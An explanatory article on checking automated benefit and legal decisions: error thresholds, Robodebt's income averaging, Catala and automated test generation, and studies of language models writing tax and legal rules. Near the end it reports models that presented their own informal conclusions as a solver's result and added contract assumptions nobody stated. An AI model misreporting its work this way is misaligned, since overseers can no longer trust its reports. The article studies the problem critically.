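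The same judge's decisions can also change over time. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) follows 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share at the end than at the start, by 33 percentage points on average. Policy and caseloads also changed, so some of the shift may be justified. But agreement between judges would be weak evidence of accuracy here, because two judges who each denied 94 percent of cases at random would still agree on about 89 percent of them.

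### What software could improve and what it could make worse

Software avoids the mistakes officials make when they are tired or forgetful. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) adds that a single nationwide program may decide similar cases more consistently, and that correcting it may be easier than retraining thousands of officials. The paper also cites research on US bail decisions, which estimated that algorithms could cut jailing by up to 42 percent with no increase in crime. However, bail decisions depend on predicting what a defendant will do, which is a different task from working out what an Act entitles someone to.

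Agencies cause more than half of SNAP payment errors, which suggests plenty of room for improvement. But better arithmetic would remove only some of these errors, because a program given the wrong income will calculate the wrong allowance, just as a clerk would. In fiscal year 2023, 55.5 percent of the discrepancies behind payment errors concerned income, and the category that includes arithmetic made up 14 percent.

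Speed may be the stronger argument. While a claim is pending, the applicant receives nothing, just as if the agency had refused it. Suppose 10,000 eligible households are each due 400 euros a month, and each wrong refusal takes a year to correct. Officials take three months to decide and wrongly refuse 1 percent, while a program decides in a day and wrongly refuses 2 percent. The officials' delay withholds 12 million euros and their wrong refusals another 480,000. The program's wrong refusals withhold 960,000, so it withholds less than a tenth as much money overall despite making twice as many mistakes.

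These sums don't measure hardship exactly. A household with savings can get through three months without the allowance, while another may lose its home after a year. But leaving delay out of the comparison would be worse. About 2.4 million asylum applications were pending in US immigration courts early in fiscal year 2026, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Total Asylum Applications*. While applicants wait, they can't plan for a settled life, and witnesses and documents become harder to find.

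Delay is mainly a reason to approve benefits faster, because someone who already receives a benefit gains nothing from losing it sooner. An agency can also shorten the wait without software by paying first and checking later, but this can be expensive. Alaska's health department attributes its high SNAP error rate (60 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2024) to continuing food aid when some documents were missing, according to NewsNation's *SNAP error rates*.

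The main objection to automation is that a machine's errors repeat. In a hypothetical country, 200,000 households receive housing allowance, and 5,000 of them have a working child and an income high enough that counting the child's wages would change the allowance. Officials get 6 percent of all cases wrong, in no particular pattern. The program's only mistake is to count the children's wages, so it gets those 5,000 cases wrong, or 2.5 percent of the total.

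| | Officials | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, all households | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions, households with a working child | 300 | 5,000 |
| Error rate for households with a working child | 6% | 100% |

The program cuts total errors by more than half, but Anna's chance of a wrong decision rises from 6 percent to 100 percent. At her next yearly review, another official would probably decide correctly, but the program would make the same error again.

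Britain's State Pension shows how a good average can hide such a group. Underpayments were only 0.3 percent of spending in 2025–26. But between 1978 and 2010 a scheme protected the pension rights of people caring for others at home, and some of them never had all their qualifying years recorded. Those missing years account for most of the money underpaid because of faulty contribution records. A program that read these records would have repeated the error for every carer affected.

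Human errors also cluster. SNAP's payment error rates in fiscal year 2023 ranged from 3.27 percent in South Dakota to 60.37 percent in Alaska, a spread too wide to be random. So an agency should look for repeated errors in both officials' decisions and the system's, instead of assuming that officials' mistakes average out.

### How sure to be before acting against someone

Sometimes the facts remain uncertain and the agency must still decide whether to stop a payment. Let *p* be the probability that the person is ineligible. Stopping the payment of an eligible person costs *H*, and continuing to pay an ineligible one costs *L*. If the agency stops the payment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If it continues, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Stopping is the better choice when

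```
(1 − p) × H < p × L
          H < p × (H + L)
          p > H / (H + L)
```

If a wrongful stop does four times as much harm as a wrongful payment, *H* is 4, *L* is 1 and the threshold is 4/5, or 80 percent. At 75 percent certainty, the expected harm is 1 from stopping and 0.75 from continuing, so the agency should keep paying. At 90 percent, it is 0.4 from stopping and 0.9 from continuing, so the agency should stop. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50 percent, much like the balance of probabilities in a civil court.

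Setting *H* and *L* is a political choice, and an agency should make it openly. *H* includes missed rent, a possible eviction and the months spent getting the decision reversed. *L* is the money paid out, minus what the agency later recovers. Britain recovered about £1.2 billion in 2025–26, against £9.9 billion in overpayments, so it does not get most of that money back. Recovery also hurts people who spent the money in good faith. Whatever result a formula gives, an agency may not act on weaker proof than the law requires.

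The threshold is the minimum certainty at which the agency may act. Of the people cut off at exactly 80 percent certainty, one in five would be eligible. The error rate across all terminations should be far lower, because most cases should be much clearer.

The probabilities must also be accurate. If a model gives a set of people an 80 percent chance of being ineligible, experts should find that about 80 in 100 of them are, both overall and within groups. An overall figure of 80 percent could combine 95 percent among people with steady wages and 50 percent among people with irregular pay. Stopping payments to the second group would have an expected loss of 2 per person, compared with 0.5 for continuing them. A hand-written rule produces no probability, but the agency can estimate one by checking a sample of the people it flags. If a rule stops payments whenever two registers show different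 addresses, and only 60 of every 100 people it flags are ineligible, the rule fails the 80 percent test.

An agency can also refer the case to an official. Suppose the staff time and delay count as a loss of 0.2, and the official always finds the right answer. With the same values of *H* and *L*, the program should then stop payments only above 95 percent, leave them running below 20 percent, and refer everything in between to the official. That range shrinks if officials are slow or often wrong, which is another reason to measure their speed and accuracy.

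### Writing the standard down

Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims, 9,500 of them from eligible households. It wrongly refuses 95 eligible households and wrongly pays 45 ineligible ones. Its supplier can truthfully advertise 98.6 percent accuracy, but the program refuses 550 households in all, so 17 percent of its refusals are wrong.

A single average can also reward the wrong behaviour. Under a US law that takes effect for most states in October 2027, a state with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of its benefit costs. The rate leaves out denials, so a state could lower it by turning away people whose cases are complicated. Setting separate limits for different kinds of failure makes this harder. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* sets goals of 6 percent or less for payment errors, 1 percent for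 errors in negative decisions, and 95 percent for applications processed on time.

A standard for Anna's housing allowance might read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

1. The program may refuse, cut off or underpay no more than 0.5 percent of entitled households. No more than 2 percent of its refusals, cuts and terminations may be wrong.
2. No more than 2 percent of its decisions may give a household more than the Act allows.
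3. In no group listed in the annex may the program refuse, cut off or underpay more than 1 percent of entitled households.
4. On the same cases, the program must make fewer wrong adverse decisions than officials do, and no more wrong favourable ones.
5. The agency must decide 95 percent of complete applications within ten working days, including those it refers to officials.
6. A difference of 5 euros a month or more counts as an error.
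7. If the agency knows of a fault that repeats in every case of one kind, it must correct the fault before the program decides such cases, even if the program meets every other limit.

The first limit is a quarter of the second because this agency considers a wrong adverse decision four times as serious as a wrong favourable one. It could defend other numbers, but it should choose them before seeing the program's results. Refusals have a separate limit because they are rare, and a large number of correct awards would otherwise hide errors among them.

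The standard needs both the fixed limits and the comparison with officials. If officials get 17 percent of refusals wrong, a program that gets 15 percent wrong is better but still unacceptable. With fixed limits alone, an agency might reject a program that narrowly misses them and keep relying on officials who miss them by far more.

The annex takes the most thought. It should include the groups that discrimination law protects, but an error in a rule may also affect people the law doesn't mention, such as households with a working teenager. Whoever writes the standard can find these groups by going through the Act and the data sources and asking whose circumstances each exception or register treats differently. For a housing allowance, they are likely to include people with irregular pay, a recent move or shared custody. Small groups need extra cases in the sample, since a random draw may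 contain only a few.

The standard should also name the person who must stop the program if it exceeds a limit. New Mexico's goal for errors in negative decisions is 1 percent, but its rate in fiscal year 2024 was 53.56 percent.

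## Turning legislation into computer rules and checking the result

An agency that has set its standard can start by checking the rules, since one mistake in them affects every case of the same kind. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example. Australian law requires payments such as unemployment and student benefits to be calculated fortnight by fortnight. Someone who earns nothing in a fortnight can therefore receive the full payment for it, even after earning a good wage earlier in the year. But the scheme relied on tax office income figures that covered the whole year.

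The Department of Human Services had been comparing its own records with the tax office's since the early 2000s. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officials investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest. Robodebt began in July 2015 and became largely automated a year later. The new system asked people to confirm or correct the tax office's figure. If they didn't supply their earnings for each fortnight, it spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt. It could issue about 20,000 notices a week. The debts went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so some people had to look for payslips more than five years old.

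Suppose a student works for half the year and studies for the other half. She earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 26,000 in all, and claims a benefit only in the other 13, when she earns nothing. In this simplified example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100. She correctly receives the full 500 dollars in each fortnight she claims. Averaging spreads her 26,000 dollars over all 26 fortnights, so the system treats her as earning 1,000 dollars in each. At that income, the formula gives her only 50 dollars a fortnight. The system calculates an overpayment of 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights and bills her for 5,850 dollars that she does not owe.

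Averaging gives the right answer for a person who earns the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission on the scheme, explains in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to earn so steadily, especially students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging can also miss a real debt. If someone on the benefit all year earns 200 dollars every second fortnight and nothing in between, her benefit should fall by 50 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights she works, but her average of 100 dollars produces no reduction.

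The royal commission heard evidence that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal (The New Daily, 2023). The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and told the department to reassess debts, explain averaging in its notices and help people gather evidence. A Senate committee wanted the program put on hold. A tribunal rejected averaging in numerous individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The scheme continued despite these objections, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful.

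By then the scheme had raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, though totals differ slightly between sources. The government had collected more than 750 million dollars of this from 381,000 people. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

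In July 2023, the commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described averaging without other evidence as "patently unreliable" in her preface (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). The commission also criticised Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme began, over what Cabinet had been told. Australia's anti-corruption commission later concluded that Morrison had relied on his department's advice.

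The software did what its designers intended. A tester who compared the program with its specification would have found the same division by 26 in both and passed the program. Testing it on the student's case would have exposed the error immediately, provided that somebody had worked out the expected answer from the Act.

### Why translation requires interpretation

*From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers have come to question turning statutes into code phrase by phrase, as programmers and lawyers had long hoped to do. Statutes leave out things that a program needs, and they arrange the rest in an order that suits readers who already know the law.

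Section 121 of the US tax code, which the *Catala* paper uses as its main example, illustrates most of the difficulties. It lets people who sell their main home keep the profit tax-free if they owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Suppose a tenant buys the house she has rented for two years, moves out immediately and sells it two years later. She has lived there for two years and owned it for two years, but never both at once. She qualifies because the two periods needn't overlap, but the sentence in the statute doesn't spell this out, so a programmer has to know it.

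The exceptions come in later paragraphs. One caps the tax-free profit at 250,000 dollars, the next raises the cap to 500,000 for some married couples, and another withdraws the benefit from anyone who used it for another sale in the previous two years. A programmer who coded only the opening paragraph would produce a program that ran without errors but exempted far too much profit for some sellers.

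Cross-references can require a program to apply a rule to facts from an earlier date. For example, a widow who sells within two years of her husband's death can still use the higher cap if the couple met the conditions immediately before he died. The program must therefore apply the rule for couples to their circumstances at that time, even though the marriage no longer exists.

Even "two years" needs a definition. For section 121, a regulation defines it as 730 days, counting every year as 365. Many laws have no such regulation, so a programmer must decide how to handle leap years, or which day falls one month after 31 January.

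Rounding raises similar questions. Suppose Anna Berg's agency converts her 400 euros a month into a daily rate of 13.333 euros. She gets 399.90 euros if the agency rounds the rate to 13.33 before multiplying by 30, and 400 if it rounds at the end. The difference is small, but the agency has to choose one method, and the choice is a legal one if the Act entitles her to 400.

Legally trained people resolve such questions differently from one another. In *Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2021) report an experiment in which three legally trained research assistants coded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week, each worked alone to code the same four exceptions, which allow people to use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism and satire. The average similarity between their files was 4.27 percent.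 The second week began with two hours spent agreeing on the key legal terms, after which they separately coded three other provisions. Similarity rose to 57.64 percent.

The experiment had only three coders and used different provisions each week, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the meeting. The first figure probably exaggerates the legal disagreement, because two people can write the same rule but name its parts differently. However, the coders still made different interpretive choices after agreeing on their terms. Similar code can also be wrong, because coders who agree on a wrong definition will all encode the same mistake.

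A team can get most of the benefit by agreeing on the names and meanings of the facts, such as "rent" or "member of the household", before writing any rules. If two people then work out the logic separately, someone can compare their versions without guessing which terms correspond.

### Writing the code beside the law

In French agencies, lawyers usually write a specification in ordinary language, and programmers write code from it, often without returning to the statute. *Catala* reports that, according to staff at one agency, the specification was often too vague to code from, so programmers spent hours on the phone asking lawyers what it meant. An inspector who later asks why the program treats a family a certain way may find that the explanation was given only in one of those calls.

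Programmers using the Catala language place each paragraph of the law directly above the code that implements it. A programmer writes the code while a lawyer watches, answers questions and checks each piece against the text. The work is slow because the pair must consider every situation that could arise. Four two-hour sessions on section 121 covered about 15 percent of it, though that part included the most commonly used exceptions.

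Catala also follows the way statutes are organised, with a general rule first and exceptions afterwards. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, use an invented income tax with a general rate of 20 percent, a lower rate for poor households and another for large families. In slightly simplified Catala, it might look like this:

```
Section 1. The rate of tax is 20 percent.

    definition rate equals 20%

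Section 2. The rate is 10 percent for a household
with an income of 10,000 dollars or less.

    exception definition rate
      under condition income <= $10,000
      consequence equals 10%

Section 3. The rate is 15 percent for a household
with three or more children.

    exception definition rate
      under condition children >= 3
      consequence equals 15%
```

A household with one child and an income of 50,000 dollars pays 20 percent. If its income is 9,000 dollars, the first exception replaces the general rule and it pays 10 percent. A household with 9,000 dollars and three children meets both exceptions, and the law has no rule for which one prevails. Catala stops and reports a conflict. Many ordinary programs would apply whichever exception the programmer wrote first, and the conflict would go unnoticed.

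Writing the law out this way has exposed mistakes in existing software. After coding the French family benefits, the Catala team compared their results with the government's online simulator on test cases and found no differences. They then read the simulator's source code, part of the open-source project OpenFisca, and found that it left out a legal exemption from an income cap for families with one child in the overseas territories. OpenFisca's developers corrected the mistake. The test cases had not revealed it, and the team found it only because they read the code closely just after working through every article of the law.

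People who check the code by reading it can also miss errors. In a small study, 18 law students with no programming experience read the Catala version of the opening of section 121, in which the researchers had deliberately changed "at most" to "at least". After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of them had spotted the mistake. The researchers found this encouraging after a two-hour introduction, and perhaps it is, but the other five were ready to approve a rule that reversed a condition in the law.

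The Catala team also used a computer-checked proof to show that the central step in converting Catala into a conventional programming language preserves the code's meaning. No such proof can show that the code means the same as the Act, because the Act is written in English or French and somebody has to interpret it first.

### Generating test cases automatically

People who write test cases by hand tend to think of ordinary households and a few obvious exceptions. CUTECat, the testing tool that Goutagny and colleagues built for Catala programs, searches for less obvious cases. It first runs the program on one invented household and records every condition that affected the result. It then reverses one of those conditions and passes the new set to a solver, software that looks for values that meet a set of logical and arithmetical requirements. If the solver finds a household that fits, CUTECat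 runs the program on it and repeats the process until no new route through the code remains.

For the invented tax, four households are enough:

| Income | Children | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | None | 20% |
| $9,000 | 0 | Low income | 10% |
| $20,000 | 3 | Large family | 15% |
| $9,000 | 3 | Both | Conflict |

Real legislation needs many more test cases. The Catala version of the French housing benefit rules runs to 19,655 lines, including the legal text, and CUTECat generated 186,390 test cases for renters in less than seven hours. CUTECat tries to choose round sums of money so that a lawyer can check the calculation more easily by hand.

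One of those cases was a real conflict in the law. It has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single bedroom, and both apply to somebody who shares a rented bedroom. Denis Merigoux, one of Catala's creators, had already noticed this while writing the code and asked the authorities which rule to use. They considered the situation unlikely and didn't answer. An agency could send such cases to an official, but someone would still have to decide what the official should do.

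The researchers also tested CUTECat on 20 versions of the program that they had deliberately made faulty by removing exceptions, duplicating them or reversing conditions. It found the fault in all 20, taking about half a second on average. Catala converts its programs into conventional languages, and CUTECat also revealed that one of these languages rounded some amounts differently from Catala itself.

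All 20 planted faults left a case with no applicable rule or with two competing ones. CUTECat can detect such faults without any information about what the law requires. But if a programmer types 25 percent instead of 20, the program still returns exactly one rate for each household, so CUTECat reports nothing. To catch that error, a lawyer has to work out the correct answers for the households CUTECat generates. With 186,390 cases, the lawyer can check only a selection, for instance at least one for each exception and each pair of exceptions that can apply together.

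Some generated cases are impossible. CUTECat generated households that were both in an overseas territory and in a housing zone that, as far as the researchers know, contains no overseas territories. Lawyers can list such combinations in advance so that the tool skips them. The tool only partly supports lists and complicated date calculations, so testers should add their own cases for month-ends, leap years and households with many members.

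### Comparing independent versions

Another way to find mistakes is to have several people or systems separately rewrite the same provision as logic or code, then look for cases where the versions give different answers. This doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) developed a method for this and tried it on versions written by language models.

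They illustrate it with a made-up provision on keeping personal data. An organisation may keep the data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It must delete the data if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has asked for erasure. The drafter left out the word joining (a) and (b). Version A uses "or", and version B uses "and".

Let *b* mean that there is a legal basis, *p* that the period has expired and *e* that the person has asked for erasure. The two versions allow the organisation to keep the data when

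```
A:  b and not (p or e)
B:  b and not (p and e)
```

Without a legal basis, both versions forbid keeping the data. With one, there are four possibilities:

| Period expired? | Erasure requested? | A: may keep? | B: may keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

The versions disagree when exactly one ground for deletion applies. Suppose a hospital has a legal basis for holding a patient's records, the retention period ended last month, and the patient hasn't asked for erasure. A lawyer reviewing the rules can say whether the hospital may keep the records more easily than they can answer an abstract question about brackets.

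A table covering every combination of three yes-or-no facts is short enough to write out by hand, but thirty facts would produce more than a billion rows. Vernie and Grabmair therefore use a solver to find the smallest combinations of facts for which two versions give different results. They had nine language models each formalize ten provisions of EU law, from the GDPR, the AI Act, consumer law and elsewhere. Because the models divided the provisions up differently and used different labels, one of the nine, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the parts that expressed the same concept.

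The nine versions of each provision form 36 pairs, making 360 pairs across all ten provisions. The researchers set aside 56 pairs that had too little in common to compare usefully. In about half of the remaining 304, the two versions gave different results for at least one case. The amount of structure two versions shared was almost unrelated to the number of cases on which their results differed. The researchers then grouped similar disagreements and selected 148 representative cases, which a language model turned into short stories for lawyers to read.

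Some of these cases exposed real ambiguity in the law. The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data, such as facial measurements, to sort people by race, but its exception mentions both law enforcement and the labelling of lawfully acquired data. In one story about a system that infers race from faces for the police, four models' versions of the law banned the system and four allowed it, depending on whether law enforcement counted as a separate exception. The European Commission and civil-society groups also disagree about the wording. Debugging cannot settle such a question, so an agency that met one would need a ruling from somebody with legal authority.

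Other disagreements were plain mistakes. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can be unfair only if the business and the customer did not negotiate it individually. One model's version of the law required two conditions for a term to count as not individually negotiated, when either should have been enough, so it did not classify a gym's 500-euro limit on liability for injuries as unfair.

Agreement between two versions proves much less than disagreement, because both can contain the same mistake. Two of the models in the gym case treated a term as "not individually negotiated" only if it was drafted in advance, although the directive gives that as just one way to qualify. Comparing those two models could not reveal the mistake. If two teams each misread one provision in 20, and their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same provision only about once in 400. In practice, provisions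 that confuse one team are likely to confuse the other. Language models trained on much of the same text may be even more likely to share mistakes.

The method has other weaknesses. The models saw only the provision itself, without the definitions and guidance a lawyer would consult, and nobody systematically checked the matching or the stories. The results are weak evidence of how well newer models write rules, which the next section covers. But an agency can use the same method on versions written by people. It can also compare its code before and after an amendment to see whether the change affects anyone it shouldn't.

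### Marking rules against real records

To find a mistake that every version shares, the agency needs evidence from outside the group that wrote them. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, used the annual reports of South Korean companies. Korean law gives small and medium-sized enterprises advantages in tax, finance and public procurement, and each listed company states in its annual report whether it qualifies as one. Bae coded the legal definition and compared the results with 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies, covering the financial years 2015 to 2023.

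The main test compares a company's average revenue over three years with a ceiling for its industry. A reform replaced the old criteria with this test in 2015, but a transitional provision let companies that had qualified under the old criteria keep their status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in the addenda, which Korean publishers print after the main text of the law and leave there long after they have expired.

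From 2015 to 2017, Bae's program agreed with the companies' statements in 83 to 86 percent of cases each year without the transitional provision, and in 89 to 90 percent with it. Over all nine years, adding the provision raised agreement only from 87.8 to 88.9 percent, because it had no direct effect after March 2018. The nine-year average would therefore make a serious omission look minor, although without the provision the program gave wrong results for a whole group of companies while it was in force.

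The same provision contains a sentence that lawyers can read in two ways. Companies that outgrow the ceiling normally keep their status for three more years. The sentence denies this grace period to companies under the transitional provision, but doesn't make clear whether they can have it once the transitional protection ends. Bae's program does not allow it. The two readings give different results in 189 of the 10,901 cases, and the companies' statements matched Bae's reading in 130 of them.

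That is a useful indication, but it doesn't settle the law. Companies assess their own status, and some seem to have copied the previous year's sentence without thinking. However, a company that says it no longer qualifies gives up valuable benefits, so it has probably considered the matter. A practising lawyer whom Bae consulted also preferred this reading, though no court has ruled on it.

Software extracted the companies' answers from their reports, and an audit found that about 2 percent of the answers in use were wrong. The split between the two readings was close before Bae corrected these errors. A 2 percent error rate hardly affects an average over 10,901 cases, but it can change the result when only 189 cases decide the question.

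Even with the corrections, Bae's full program disagreed with the companies in 11 percent of cases. A sample suggested that much of this came from missing facts. About a third of the disagreements seemed to involve rules on a company's independence from larger groups, which the program left out, and about a quarter seemed to involve grace periods that companies had used before the data began. A disagreement with a record is therefore a reason to investigate, but it may have nothing to do with how anyone read the law.

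### Choosing the answer key

The programmer who wrote a rule is the most convenient source of expected answers for testing it, but those answers are also the most likely to make the program look correct. Suppose the programmer of Anna's housing allowance mistakenly believes that rent excludes heating. He writes a program that awards her 360 euros, then a test case with 360 euros as the correct answer, and the program passes. The test can catch a typing error but not his misunderstanding, because the expected answer is based on the same misunderstanding.

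Bae measured how much difference this can make. A language model given exactly the provisions it needed wrote programs that agreed with Bae's own program in 98.9 percent of cases and with the companies' statements in 89.0 percent. Anyone who saw only the first figure would think the work was almost finished. Some of the gap reflects missing facts and errors in the statements, so 89.0 percent isn't the programs' true legal accuracy.

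An agency that tests a new program against its past decisions, and treats those decisions as correct, will reject improvements and carry its old mistakes into the new system. If the Australian government had tested a replacement for Robodebt against the debts it had already issued, a program that averaged income, as Robodebt did, would have scored close to 100 percent. A lawful program would have been marked wrong for every student and casual worker who did not actually owe the money.

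Past decisions can also be a poor answer key for checking computer rules, even when they were lawful. Bae studied a German rule that allows hospitals to perform certain operations only if they do a minimum number of them. Insurers could turn away a hospital only if they had "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast of that number. Within four years, the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34 to 64 percent. Using one year's decisions as the answer key would mark many of another year's as wrong, when the difficulty is that the test requires judgement.

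A better answer key starts with lawyers who took no part in writing the rules and haven't seen the code. They work out each answer from the Act, the regulations and the relevant court decisions, and note the provisions they relied on. For Robodebt, the tribunal decisions that rejected averaging would have been a good starting point. Official calculators and worked examples can add more cases, though they also contain mistakes, as OpenFisca's missing exemption shows.

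Past decisions are most useful for finding the cases that lawyers should review. Suppose the housing agency runs its new rules on 2,000 old files, and in 120 of them the result differs from the officials' decision. Lawyers review all 120 and find that the officials were wrong in 70, the program was wrong in 30, and the file lacked a necessary fact in 15. In the remaining five, the Act supports either answer.

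The 30 program errors found so far may not be all of them, because the officials and the program may have made the same mistake in some of the 1,880 files on which they agree. The lawyers check a random 200 of those files and find that both were wrong in four, or 2 percent. That suggests about 38 more errors among the 1,880, for a total of around 68. A sample this small leaves a lot of uncertainty, but checking it is far better than assuming that agreement means the answer is right.

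The five open cases shouldn't count for or against the program. The agency can ask for an official interpretation or a court ruling, and have officials decide such cases until it gets one. If it has to choose an interpretation in the meantime, it should publish the choice so that people like Anna know they can challenge it.

Every answer in the key also needs a date. Bae calculated tax on 2,000 invented US returns and found that using the previous year's law changed the bill by at least 1 percent in half of them. Anna's 400 euros will be wrong for new claims once parliament changes the 80 percent rate. The agency should keep the old answer for claims about earlier months and add a new case for later months to the tests it runs before each release.

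## Using language models to write rules or decide cases

An agency can use a language model either to decide each case, reading the Act and the claimant's file every time, or to write a program from the Act. In the second approach, people check and freeze the program before it decides any real case, and the model has no part in those decisions.

A frozen program gives Anna Berg 400 euros every time it receives the same facts. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it might award her 400 euros today and 360 tomorrow because it left out the heating. An agency can reduce this randomness and require the supplier to keep the same version running, but rewording one sentence in the file could still change the result.

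People can compare a program with the Act, section by section, before the first claim arrives. A model that decides cases directly has no list of rules to check, so the agency has to judge it by its results on test cases. The program can also show Anna the two amounts it used, 520 and 120 euros. A model may write a clearer letter, but its result can differ from the one its reasoning reached. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports 132 failures on simple text procedures, mostly by small models. In 42 of them, the model worked out the right answer step by step and then gave a different one.

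Language models have an advantage with facts that nobody foresaw. Suppose Anna pays 500 euros of her rent in cash and clears snow for her landlord in place of the other 150. A program with a single field for rent has nowhere to record the work, while a model reading the lease can notice the arrangement. However, the Act doesn't settle whether the work counts as rent, and a model may pick an answer without mentioning that the question is open. It is safer to have the model flag the lease for an official and leave the calculation to the program.

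### Computing tax returns and writing tax programs

Writing such programs by hand is expensive. The US tax authority's filing system, Direct File, took more than two years and 16 million dollars to build. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write these programs, and whether they could compute tax returns without one.

For direct computation, a model received a taxpayer's details and the official instructions and filled in the return, in some runs with access to web search. For the other approach, the model wrote a program from the forms and instructions. The researchers compared two ways of correcting the program, both using example returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package. In ordinary self-correction, the model received the results of running the program and revised the whole program. In the researchers' own method, software found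 the incorrect lines of the return, and the model rewrote the code for those lines.

The final test used returns written by accountants, which the models had not seen during correction. A return counted as correct only if every line was right. These are the results for tax year 2025:

| Model | Direct, unaided | Direct, with web search | Program, first attempt | Program, self-corrected | Program, corrected line by line |
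|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38% | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (Medium) | – | – | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40% | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 6% | – | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | – | – | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The columns don't seem to cover the same returns. The paper describes a test set of 51, but the figures for direct computation are all multiples of 2 percent, which fits 50 returns, and those for programs are all multiples of 2.5 percent, which fits 40. If those counts are right, GPT-6 got 33 of 50 returns right with web search, and its first program got 38 of 40 right. Even if that program had failed on all ten missing returns, it would have got 38 of 50 right, still more than the 33 from direct computation.

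The order is reversed for Claude Opus 5.5, which computed about 32 of 50 returns correctly with web search, while its first program got only 21 of 40 right. Self-correction raised the program's score to 38 of 40. Most of the benefit of writing a program came from correcting it against worked examples, which the models computing returns directly did not have.

The researchers' method helped GPT-5.5 a great deal but did worse than ordinary self-correction for both Claude models and Kimi K3. The researchers suspect that the Claude models' developers had already optimized them for debugging whole programs. Neither method made the small Qwen model perform well.

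Self-correction can also make a program worse. GPT-6's first program got all 51 returns for tax year 2024 right, but its self-corrected program got only 44 right. Claude Opus 5.5's result fell from 47 to 39. An agency should therefore keep every earlier version and, after each correction, rerun all its test cases, including those that passed before.

GPT-5.5's 2024 program contained a typical systematic error. It got the refund line wrong, so every taxpayer due a refund received an incorrect return, while taxpayers who owed money were unaffected.

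Tax forms are easier to turn into code than statutes. Each line of a form is an instruction to add, subtract or compare, and the tax authority has already settled many questions of interpretation. It also updates the forms and instructions each year, whereas a programmer working from a statute may have to piece the current law together from amendments and cross-references. If a form misstates the law, a perfect translation will repeat the mistake. An agency should expect lower scores when a model starts from an Act like Anna's, which leaves terms such as "rent" and "household" undefined.

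### Rules that run but misstate the law

Some faults in generated rules are easy to notice because the code doesn't run or a checking tool rejects it, and somebody has to fix them before the code can be used to decide cases. Faults are more dangerous when the code runs and gives plausible results but applies a different rule from the one in the law.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found both kinds in a study of confidentiality agreements. Each question paired a contract clause with a statement, and the model had to work out whether the clause proved the statement, contradicted it or left it open. The models translated the clause and the statement into logic and wrote code for a solver called Z3. When the code failed, the researchers returned it with the error message, up to three times. These are the shares of questions for which a model still had no usable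 code:

| Model | No usable code |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.7% |

The researchers also asked each model to run the solver on its own translation and report the answer. All five models sometimes reported a definite result when the solver had found the question open from the same translation. The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent if unusable code is left out. In these cases, the models had reasoned informally and presented their conclusions as the solver's.

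An accuracy score would not have revealed this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human answers 83.0 percent of the time when it reported the result itself, but only 74.5 percent when the researchers ran the solver on its translations. The model's informal reasoning sometimes made up for gaps in its translations. So an agency that needs a solver's answer has to run the solver itself and keep the output.

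The model also invented assumptions in its translations. One clause required a party to return materials on request, and the model added permissions and continuing duties that appeared nowhere in the contract. But lawyers often read unstated assumptions into contracts too, and the study's two trained annotators disagreed on 19 percent of the questions. A model should therefore list each assumption separately, so that a lawyer can accept or reject it.

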